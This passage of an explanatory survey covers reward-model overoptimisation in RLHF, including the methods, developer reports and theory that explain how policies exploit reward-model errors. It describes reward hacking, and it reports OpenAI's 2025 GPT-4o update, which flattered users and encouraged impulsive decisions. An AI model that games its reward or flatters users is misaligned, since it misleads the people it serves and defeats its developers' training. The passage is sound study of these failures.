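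The first and fifth rows give the cleanest comparison because those two reward models were trained on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes, and differed only in the starting model. The reward model that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 9.4 points higher on the benchmark but led to a PPO result 3.1 points lower. Both starting models descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a good reward model's training recipe to a model related to the policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

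The researchers do not establish why the relationship matters. The Llama-based reward models could rank the starting policy's answers well, as their best-of-16 results show. But best-of-16 moves only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, and PPO can move much further, so the reward models' scores may have become unreliable during PPO training. Alternatively, their scores may have been on a different scale, which would change the effective strength of a fixed KL penalty. The researchers tried one weaker penalty, and the gap remained. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model's scores are spread, which affects the size of the policy gradient.

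For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best PPO checkpoint across several training settings. These results therefore leave out any later decline and make the reward models look better than a full training run would.

Even with better prompts, a fixed test can also miss errors that matter during optimisation, because its answers exist before optimisation begins. A test of 8,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing the overrated one-in-a-million output described earlier, and a single error would barely change the accuracy anyway. Reinforcement learning may still find that output. Higher accuracy under shift is therefore useful evidence about a reward model, but weaker evidence about what a policy will do after thousands of updates against it.

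### Preserving the language model's hidden states

A reward model's knowledge of language comes from pretraining and is mostly in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token before its output layer. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, so training on its early errors also changes the rest of the network and can distort hidden states that were useful for unfamiliar text.

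Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer beside the new one. The two layers read the same hidden states, and the network minimises a combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, and α sets the balance between it and L_text. In the simplest version, L_text trains the network to give high probability to the preferred answer in each pair. The hidden states must then remain good enough for writing text while the network learns to score answers. The method needs neither extra data nor a second reward model.

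The researchers derived this loss by imagining a reward model trained against an adversary, with a penalty equal to the highest KL-penalised score that any policy could obtain from the model. The policy that maximises this score has the exact formula given earlier. Under an additional assumption, substituting that formula turns the penalty into a loss on the text of the preferred answers. In practice, the researchers let the text layer and the scoring layer have separate weights, which breaks the exact link between policy and reward. The derivation therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it withstands an adversary.

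The table gives accuracies in per cent. Unified-Feedback is the source of the training pairs, and the other two datasets are unfamiliar.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
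| 40,000 | Three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss added only 1.1 points on familiar data but 6.4 and 2.2 on the two unfamiliar datasets. The benefit was larger when training data was scarce. A reward model trained with the text loss on 40,000 pairs beat an ordinary one trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar datasets. A model with frozen hidden states scored only 63.8 per cent on familiar data after training on 400,000 pairs, so the hidden states need to change somewhat. The gains also varied with the version of the method. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs, one variant with a DPO-style text loss and a simpler scoring layer scored below the ordinary reward model on the first RewardBench.

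Yang and colleagues also optimised against these reward models and judged the results with a gold model. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, the selected answers reached a gold score of 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under PPO, the baseline methods' gold scores kept falling while their proxy scores rose, but the gold score rose with the text loss. The gold score with the text loss also held up when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the training labels. These results make the accuracy gains more convincing, because here the policy could move towards answers that the reward model scored wrongly. But the PPO runs lasted only one pass over 20,000 samples, so the text loss may have only delayed the fall.

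### Reweighting old comparisons

The text loss makes a reward model more robust to shifts in general. A different approach aims its accuracy at the outputs that the current policy produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this by retraining the reward model on its original comparisons with new weights. A pair gets the weight

w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x)]

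where π is the current policy and π₀ the policy that produced the pair. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce count for more. This technique, called importance weighting, makes the average loss on the old pairs an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy.

If a reward model could represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data from π₀ would be enough and the weights would be unnecessary. Real reward models only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which outputs matter. Suppose a reward model can only add a fixed amount c for each extra sentence. In 90 of 100 comparisons, both answers are short and labellers prefer the one with an extra sentence. In the other ten, both answers are already long and labellers prefer the one without the extra sentence. An unweighted fit gives σ(c) = 0.9, so c = 2.2. Now suppose the policy has moved to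 long answers, and the ratio w is 25 times larger for the ten long pairs than for the rest. The ten long pairs then count as 250, so σ(c) = 90/340 and c = −1.0, which means the reward model now penalizes each extra sentence.

A drawback of the correction is that ten comparisons now carry nearly three quarters of the total weight. The paper's error bound reflects this, since it grows in proportion to the largest weight. The correction also can't supply information that the data lacks. If none of the comparisons had involved long answers, no choice of weights could have revealed that labellers dislike padding in them.

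The weights for whole texts vary enormously, so in the language experiments the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 and capped the large ones. This removes nearly all of the correction. A pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce than π₀ keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, and the factor of 25 in the example would shrink to 1.003.

Nevertheless, the full method worked better than ordinary PPO. On the Reddit summarisation task, a gold model preferred the summaries from its 1-billion-parameter policies to the dataset's reference summaries in 73.6 per cent of comparisons, against 62.9 per cent for PPO, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgement, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Gains on a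 chatbot task were smaller, about three or four points.

Only part of this improvement comes from the reweighted reward model. After each round, the method also replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the policy it has just trained. The researchers tested the changes separately in single runs on the summarisation task:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference but the old reward model | 67.5% |
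| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone brought 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with one retraining. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. In another set of runs, the researchers tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, which changes the weights greatly, and found win rates between 70.0 and 74.4 per cent with no clear trend. The second retraining added more, so reweighting may well help, but the evidence for the moving KL reference is stronger. The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs only in a two-dimensional toy problem, where accuracy fell as the policy moved and retraining with unflattened weights restored much of it.

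### Reading the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives it the policy's hidden states as an additional input. They had noticed that in the policy's deeper layers, answers with the same preference label tended to have more similar hidden states than answers with different labels. They reasoned that these states carry information about answer quality and change as the policy changes.

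At each step, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the system saves the hidden states from the policy's last layer. A small attention module selects information from those states and mixes it into the reward model's representation of the answer, and this information gains influence as training proceeds. After the policy update, the attention module and scoring layer train on a new pair, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in the group. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute. A second loss term favors a sharper separation between scores within a group.

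On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the original reward model was 72.3 per cent accurate. Attaching the untrained module lowered this to 68.3 per cent with one policy and 69.2 per cent with another. After training, accuracy rose to 77.4 and 78.6 per cent respectively. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a leave-one-out baseline, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent, and the answers became slightly shorter. On Reddit summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent.

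It's surprising that this works, because nobody labels the new pairs, and the winner is whichever answer the reward model scored highest. If the model overrates padding, a padded answer becomes the winner and the update reinforces the mistake. Any new information must therefore come from the hidden states, and one ablation suggests that they contribute something. When the researchers replaced the states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate was 25.4 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent from ordinary training.

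In another ablation, R2M without the comparison loss still reached 31.5 per cent, keeping about half of the total gain, although the remaining loss uses no preference labels and only sharpens differences between scores. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger training signal rather than more accurate rewards. The accuracy test can't settle this because its comparisons come from the same dataset as the training prompts, and a rise of five or six points there doesn't measure how well the reward model judges the answers of a heavily optimised policy.

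### Accounts from developers

Commercial training optimizes against reward models harder than most of these experiments do, and millions of people use the resulting models. Developers' reports can therefore describe errors that no test set covered. But a company usually changes several things at once and has little reason to pay for a second run that changes only one, so the reports rarely show which change caused an error.

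In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the problem in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the effect.

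A small calculation shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a candid one, while the user-feedback reward gives it two points more. If the user-feedback reward is weighted at 0.3, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower in total. At 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher and the policy gradient starts to favour flattery, even though neither reward model has become less accurate at predicting its own labels.

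The GPT-4o case is only partial evidence about distribution shift. A reward model could predict user ratings perfectly, even on the policy's newest outputs, and still reward flattery because users like it. The problem would then be the choice of ratings as the target. OpenAI's account also allows for other causes, since the update changed the use of memory and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish runs that removed the changes one at a time.

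The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trials relied on users' reactions, which were also the source of the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing.

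DeepSeek reported a problem that fits overoptimisation more closely. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in January 2025, with rules instead of a neural reward model. A program checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether code passed its tests, and another rule checked the format. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, the company avoided neural reward models because they were prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

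The first version of the report offered little evidence for the claim about exploitation, but a revised version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, added some. To train the full R1 model for general use, DeepSeek needed a reward model for helpfulness, because no rule can check whether advice is good. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that its DeepSeek-V3 model had ranked. To limit the bias towards long answers, it made the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. During training with this reward model, the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse.

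This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's account because the proxy rose while an independent measure fell in a real training run. It still doesn't show that the helpfulness scores were wrong. The policy might have given more helpful everyday answers while losing some programming skill, and checking this would require human ratings of the everyday answers. DeepSeek responded by using the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last reinforcement learning stage.

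## Theory: how a small average error becomes a large one

A fixed test can miss a rare error that optimisation later makes common. The harm depends on how much optimisation changes each error's weight in the average.

### One overrated output

Suppose the reference policy produces a particular output once in a thousand samples. Every output has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except this one, which it scores 5. The average error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 5, or 0.005.

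The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the factor for the overrated output is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so its weight rises from 0.001 to 22.0. The other outputs keep a combined weight of 0.999, so the optimal policy produces the overrated output with probability 22.0/23.0, or about 96 per cent.

| β | Probability of the overrated output | Average error under the optimal policy | KL divergence (nats) |
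|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 55.9% | 2.79 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.78 | 6.43 |

At β = 0.5, the average error under the optimal policy is almost a thousand times as large as under the reference policy. At β = 2, the penalty keeps the average error small, but only because the worst error isn't too large, which can't be determined from the average under the reference policy. If the output were ten times as rare and overrated by 50, that average would still be 0.005, but the optimal policy would produce the output almost every time, even at β = 2.

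### Coverage

The change of weights can be written as an equation. If e(y) is the error on output y, then

E_π[e] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · e]

so each error counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy produces that output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a limit on the average error under the new policy:

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(C · ε²), where C = E_π[π/π₀] and ε² = E_π₀[e²]

Here ε² is the mean squared error under the reference policy, and C is the coverage coefficient. C equals 1 if the two policies are the same, and 1/p for a policy that always gives one output whose probability under the reference policy is p. C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a similar inequality for reward models fitted to comparisons, using errors in score differences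 instead of errors in scores.

In the worked example, ε² is 0.001 × 25, or 0.025. At β = 0.5, C is about 915 and the limit is 4.78, which equals the actual error because all the error is on the output that the policy moved towards. At β = 2, the limit is 0.17 and the actual error is 0.06. A constant error of 0.16 on every output would have about the same ε² but do no harm, because it cancels out of the policy gradient. The inequality therefore gives the worst case for the measured ε².

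KL divergence is a poor substitute for C because C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If a policy devotes 1 per cent of its outputs to something the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats, but its C is about 100,000. A large KL divergence does guarantee a large C, because the logarithm of C is never smaller than the KL divergence. A policy 10 nats from the reference therefore has a C of at least 22,000, and the limit on its average error is at least 148 times ε.

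Good coverage can also support a positive guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ under the reference policy. For single answers, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy, the same inequality gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))) / ρ

At ρ = 0.9, a policy with C = 2 must raise the proxy by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain, and a policy with C = 101 must raise it by more than 4.4. The method in *Correlated Proxies* subtracts a penalty based on this term. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. To set that strength, a developer must estimate ρ, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

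### Low training error with high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with some better policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that low average error can't rule out high regret. They fix a prompt and a reference policy, and consider any algorithm that can sample from that policy, look up its probabilities and query the reward model, but never sees a true reward. Take any value C* of at least 16 that some policy's coverage coefficient reaches. Then there is a true reward function, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C* for which

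regret ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and C* = 100, the regret is at least 0.25, a quarter of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

A simple case shows why a better algorithm can't avoid this problem. Suppose the reference policy produces each of two outputs, A and B, with probability 0.001. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the reward model scores both 0.5. It scores everything else correctly, at 0, so its root mean squared error ε under the reference policy is only 0.022. The scores are the same whether A or B is the good output, so any algorithm that relies on them has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

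This lower bound is about missed gains. An algorithm that returned the reference policy unchanged would have high regret too, and nobody would call that overoptimisation. The researchers' results on best-of-n sampling come closer to the rise and fall in the gold-model experiments. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they show that

regret ≤ C*/n + √(n · ε²)

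The term C*/n falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output. The other term rises because a larger sample also includes rarer outputs, whose errors barely affected ε². The factor n comes from the coverage coefficient of best-of-n, which is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, when no two scores tie.

Huang, Block and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret does grow like √(n · ε²), even though a good policy lies close to the reference. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), whereas under a more cautious sampling rule it shrinks in proportion to ε. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n first rose and then fell as n increased. The theorem doesn't give the n at which accuracy will start to fall for a given reward model. The constructed problems put the errors where they do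 most damage, and a real reward model's errors may do less.

### When the KL penalty is too weak

Coverage is a reason to use a stricter penalty than KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the need with a prompt that has four possible outputs. The numbers below are for their example with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Learned score | Probability under the KL-penalised optimum |
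|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

Training selects one of two reward functions, the true one or one that swaps the scores of the two rare outputs. In about 14 per cent of datasets of this size, neither rare output appears, so both functions fit the labels equally well and training may select the wrong one. The wrong function has a mean squared error of only 0.001 under the reference policy, but the policy that is optimal for it earns a true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for a policy that always gives the ordinary answer.

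A larger β would avoid this outcome but keep the policy closer to the reference, which gives worthless answers half the time. An intermediate β works fairly well in this small example, but the researchers give a more elaborate one in which no β does.

The problem comes from the exponential in the KL-penalised optimum. If scores lie between 0 and R, this optimum can multiply an output's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces the maximum to roughly 1 + R/β. In the first worked example, replacing the KL penalty with β(C − 1)/2 gives the overrated output a probability of 1.1 per cent at β = 0.5, compared with 96 per cent under the KL penalty. The stricter penalty would limit a rare output just as much if its high score were correct.

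### Heavy-tailed errors

All these examples have a largest possible error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors have no upper limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rarer as their size increases.

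A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a Gaussian. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. Those outputs then add at least c to the average reward, since c/t times t is c. The table shows the KL divergence that results from raising the average by at least 10 for a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

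| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy gets its extra proxy reward from rarer and more extreme outputs and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't change the average true reward by much, so the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward stays about where it began. If the true reward also has a heavy tail, it isn't guaranteed to stay there, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the work, notes that it could even fall without limit.

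This result needs no assumption about how the error and the true reward are related. Optimising harder is safe, however, if the two are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit. The true reward of the KL-penalised optimum then grows without bound as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a natural weaker one, that errors average zero at every level of true reward, isn't enough. Suppose the true reward follows a standard Gaussian. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive a Gaussian error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive the correct score. About one sample in a billion is a correctly scored output above 6, but about one in a thousand is a mediocre output with an error large enough to put its score above 6. Raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse, so the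 outputs selected this way remain mediocre however high the threshold is.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which have 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. These scores looked roughly Gaussian, which suggests a light tail, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of outputs would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

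This is modest evidence. A sample of 16,000 texts gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The researchers measured the scores rather than the errors, since nobody knows the true rewards. A real reward model's scores on texts of limited length also have a maximum, so the theorem can apply only approximately, over the range where extreme scores keep appearing.

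If reward models have light tails, the theorem about independent errors predicts no overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed a lot of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, because outputs with large errors may have features that readers dislike. They also say that the models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

Even with a heavy tail, a training run may never find the policies in the theorem. In the second row of the table, the reference policy produces the relevant outputs once in a billion samples, so a run would probably never sample one. Capping the reward rules out the unlimited case. But a cap can distort a task whose real gains and losses are extreme, such as trading shares. It also doesn't prevent every smaller failure, since a cap of 5 would have left the first worked example unchanged.

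### Sampling, reward shift and clipping

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) combines coverage with two other sources of error. It compares the objective a developer can compute with the one the developer cares about. The first uses the learned reward, n prompts with K outputs each, and a clipped KL penalty. The second uses the true reward, the exact penalty, and all possible prompts and outputs. Clipping limits each output's log ratio, ℓ = log(π/π₀), to the range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme outputs don't dominate the estimate.

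For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the two objectives is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than the sum of three terms:

| Source of error | Upper limit | Can a developer estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))) | Yes, from the chosen settings alone |
| Reward shift | √(C · ε²) | Usually not |
| KL clipping | β · E[amount by which \|ℓ\| exceeds τ] | Yes, from the policy's own outputs |

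The sampling term accounts for chance variation in the sample. With 1,000 prompts, four outputs each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.21, and with 10,000 prompts it falls to 0.07. These figures hold for a policy chosen in advance. If the developer uses the same 1,000 prompts to pick the best of 100 saved checkpoints, the term rises to 0.31.

The clipping term doesn't shrink with more data, because clipping changes the objective. Suppose the coefficient is 0.1 and the limit is 10. If 1 per cent of outputs have a log ratio of 30, which is 20 above the limit, and the rest stay within it, the term is 0.1 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.02. A developer can estimate the term from the average excess across sampled outputs, although the estimate will be unstable if very large ratios are rare.

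A lower τ reduces the sampling term but increases the clipping term, so Tang and colleagues derive the value that best balances the two. With the settings above, this value clips the most extreme 14 per cent of log ratios. They also find that, if every output uses the same share of a fixed budget, sampling one output per prompt gives the smallest sampling term. This advice is for measuring the objective and can't be applied directly to GRPO, which needs a group of outputs for each prompt. The main text reports no experiments that test either rule.

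The reward-shift term is the coverage limit from before, except that C now also includes any difference between the labelled prompts and the prompts used in training. This term matters most for overoptimisation and is the hardest to measure. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually can't determine ε² from pairwise labels, because labellers report which answer they prefer and never the true reward. C is also hard to measure. A developer who knows both policies' probabilities could average π/π₀ over sampled outputs, but for long texts a few enormous ratios dominate that average, and the sample may contain none of them. For answers written by people or by another company's model, the probabilities may not be available.

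The bound also requires that any prompt the policy now receives, and any output it produces, could have appeared in the labelled data. Outputs meet this requirement in theory, because language models normally give every text some positive probability, but C may be extremely large. Prompts can fail to meet it. For example, if users raise a subject that the labelled prompts excluded, C is infinite.

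Even when C is finite, the limit soon stops being informative, because two rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway. If ε = 0.1, the reward-shift term reaches 1 at C = 100, and every policy more than 4.6 nats from the reference has a larger C. Reducing ε to 0.01, a hundredfold reduction in mean squared error, extends this distance only to 9.2 nats. Some of the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues went further than that. A reward model may still work well at such distances, but a low error on the original data no longer guarantees it.

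Labelling new outputs from the current policy improves the guarantee much faster. If half of the labelled outputs come from that policy, no output is more than twice as common under the policy as in the labelled data, so C can't exceed 2 for the same prompts. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the overrated output would make up 48 per cent of this mixed data, and the old reward model's mean squared error would jump from 0.025 to about 12. A test on the mixed data would easily detect an error that large, and retraining could correct it. The limit on C may no longer hold once the policy changes again.

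## Theory: when the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way

The results on coverage compare policies but don't describe how training would get from one to another. A training run follows estimated gradients, and it can stall even if the reward model ranks every output correctly. The objective may be almost flat, or it may have a clear slope that sampling noise hides. Errors in the reward model's scores can also reverse the slope.

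### A flat objective and a noisy estimate

As an example, suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and includes an explanation in its answer with probability σ(θ), currently 0.5. The derivative of log π is then +0.5 for an answer with an explanation and −0.5 for one without. The baseline is the average score.

Suppose the score depends only on whether an answer includes an explanation, which adds 0.001. The advantages are +0.0005 and −0.0005, so every sampled answer gives the same estimate of the gradient, 0.00025, which is also its exact value. More samples would not improve the estimate, because it has no noise. Training is slow because the objective is nearly flat.

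Suppose instead that an explanation adds a full point, but features that θ does not control make the scores vary with a standard deviation of 10. The exact gradient is 0.25, a thousand times larger than before, but a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of about 5, or 20 times the gradient. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 takes 400 samples. More samples would help in this case because the slope is steep enough.

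Reward variance measures how much scores differ across the policy's own outputs to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn against confusing it with gradient noise, which is what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by "variance". Problems arise when gradient noise is high or when reward variance is low.

### Why low reward variance flattens the objective

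The connection between reward variance and the gradient follows from the formula for the policy gradient. Write A for an output's reward minus the average reward, s for the standard deviation of the rewards, and G for the greatest length that ∇log π has for any output. Then

‖∇E[r]‖ = ‖E[A∇log π]‖ ≤ E[|A| · ‖∇log π‖] ≤ G · E|A| ≤ G · s

The last step holds because an average absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation. If the policy's outputs all receive nearly the same reward, s and the gradient are both small, whether that reward is high or low.

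Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for language models:

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 6Lγ · s^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's internal scores for the next token change with its parameters. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For a language model, G is at most 2Lγ, so the short argument above gives a somewhat tighter limit, but both limits support the same conclusion. The researchers also showed that PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates and stays close to it while the policy has changed little, so PPO has the same problem.

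A higher learning rate does not solve the problem. The bound applies to each prompt separately, and a higher learning rate enlarges the updates for every prompt, so prompts with varied rewards still dominate the batch. Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, leaves the same imbalance because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on example answers, does not depend on reward variance. In the earlier toy policy with two possible answers, the reward gradient is p(1 − p) when the scores are correct, while the gradient of the supervised loss has size 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the reward gradient is about 0.001 and the supervised gradient is 0.999. For a simple linear model, Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/s² to learn the right answer, while supervised training takes time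 on the order of log(1/s). With s = 0.01 and constants left out, these times are 10,000 and about 4.6.

To test whether a flat objective alone can stall training, they removed gradient noise by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its predictions over several labels per example, then gave a reward of 1 for one label and −1 for all others. For some examples, the rewarded label was one the model had learned to avoid, so nearly all its predictions earned −1 and the reward variance was small. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

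Many prompts in NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, had low rewards with almost no variance. Ordinary PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101 on this dataset, and the usual remedies all did worse. Learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher gave between 0.012 and 0.053, sampling more varied outputs gave at most 0.077, and a bonus for varied outputs gave at most 0.080. A supervised phase before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 40 per cent of the steps and 1 per cent of the labelled prompts, kept 96 per cent of that reward. The models were small by current standards, and the rewards did not come from human preferences.

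### The time needed to gain reward

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues rule this out. Let v be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

t ≥ C / v^(1/3)

Time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, in the limit of very small steps. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the outputs and how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10.

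The exponent comes from a limit on how fast the variance itself can grow. With the KL penalty counted as part of the reward, the proof shows that dv/dt ≤ c · v^(4/3) for some constant c. It follows that

d(v^(−1/3))/dt = −⅓ · v^(−4/3) · dv/dt ≥ −c/3

So v^(−1/3) cannot fall faster than a constant rate. If v starts tiny, v^(−1/3) starts large and takes a correspondingly long time to fall. During that time the gradient stays small and the parameters hardly move, so the same limit holds for the true reward, even though training uses only the proxy.

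The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress. C can also change during training, because a neural network may become more responsive to its parameters. This could in principle offset low variance.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues use this difference to prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong.

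The slow model ranks all outputs correctly but squeezes their scores into a tiny range. The fast model gives one good output a score of 1 and all the others much lower scores, which rank them backwards. With 100 possible outputs, it correctly ranks only the 99 pairs that contain the good output, out of 4,950, an accuracy of 2 per cent. It still pushes the policy steadily towards the good output. The time this takes is at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the initial policy's probability of producing the good output y, so the bound is small only if the initial policy already produces y reasonably often.

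A less extreme example has three outputs, each with probability one third and its own adjustable parameter:

| Output | True reward | Accurate but compressed score | Inaccurate but spread-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The inaccurate scores put B and C in the wrong order, but at the start of training the true reward rises about 600 times faster with them than with the accurate scores.

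Multiplying the compressed scores by 1,000 works here because the gradients are exact. In a real run, it would also multiply the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues report that such scaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They leave open whether better scaling methods, combined with more samples per prompt, would help.

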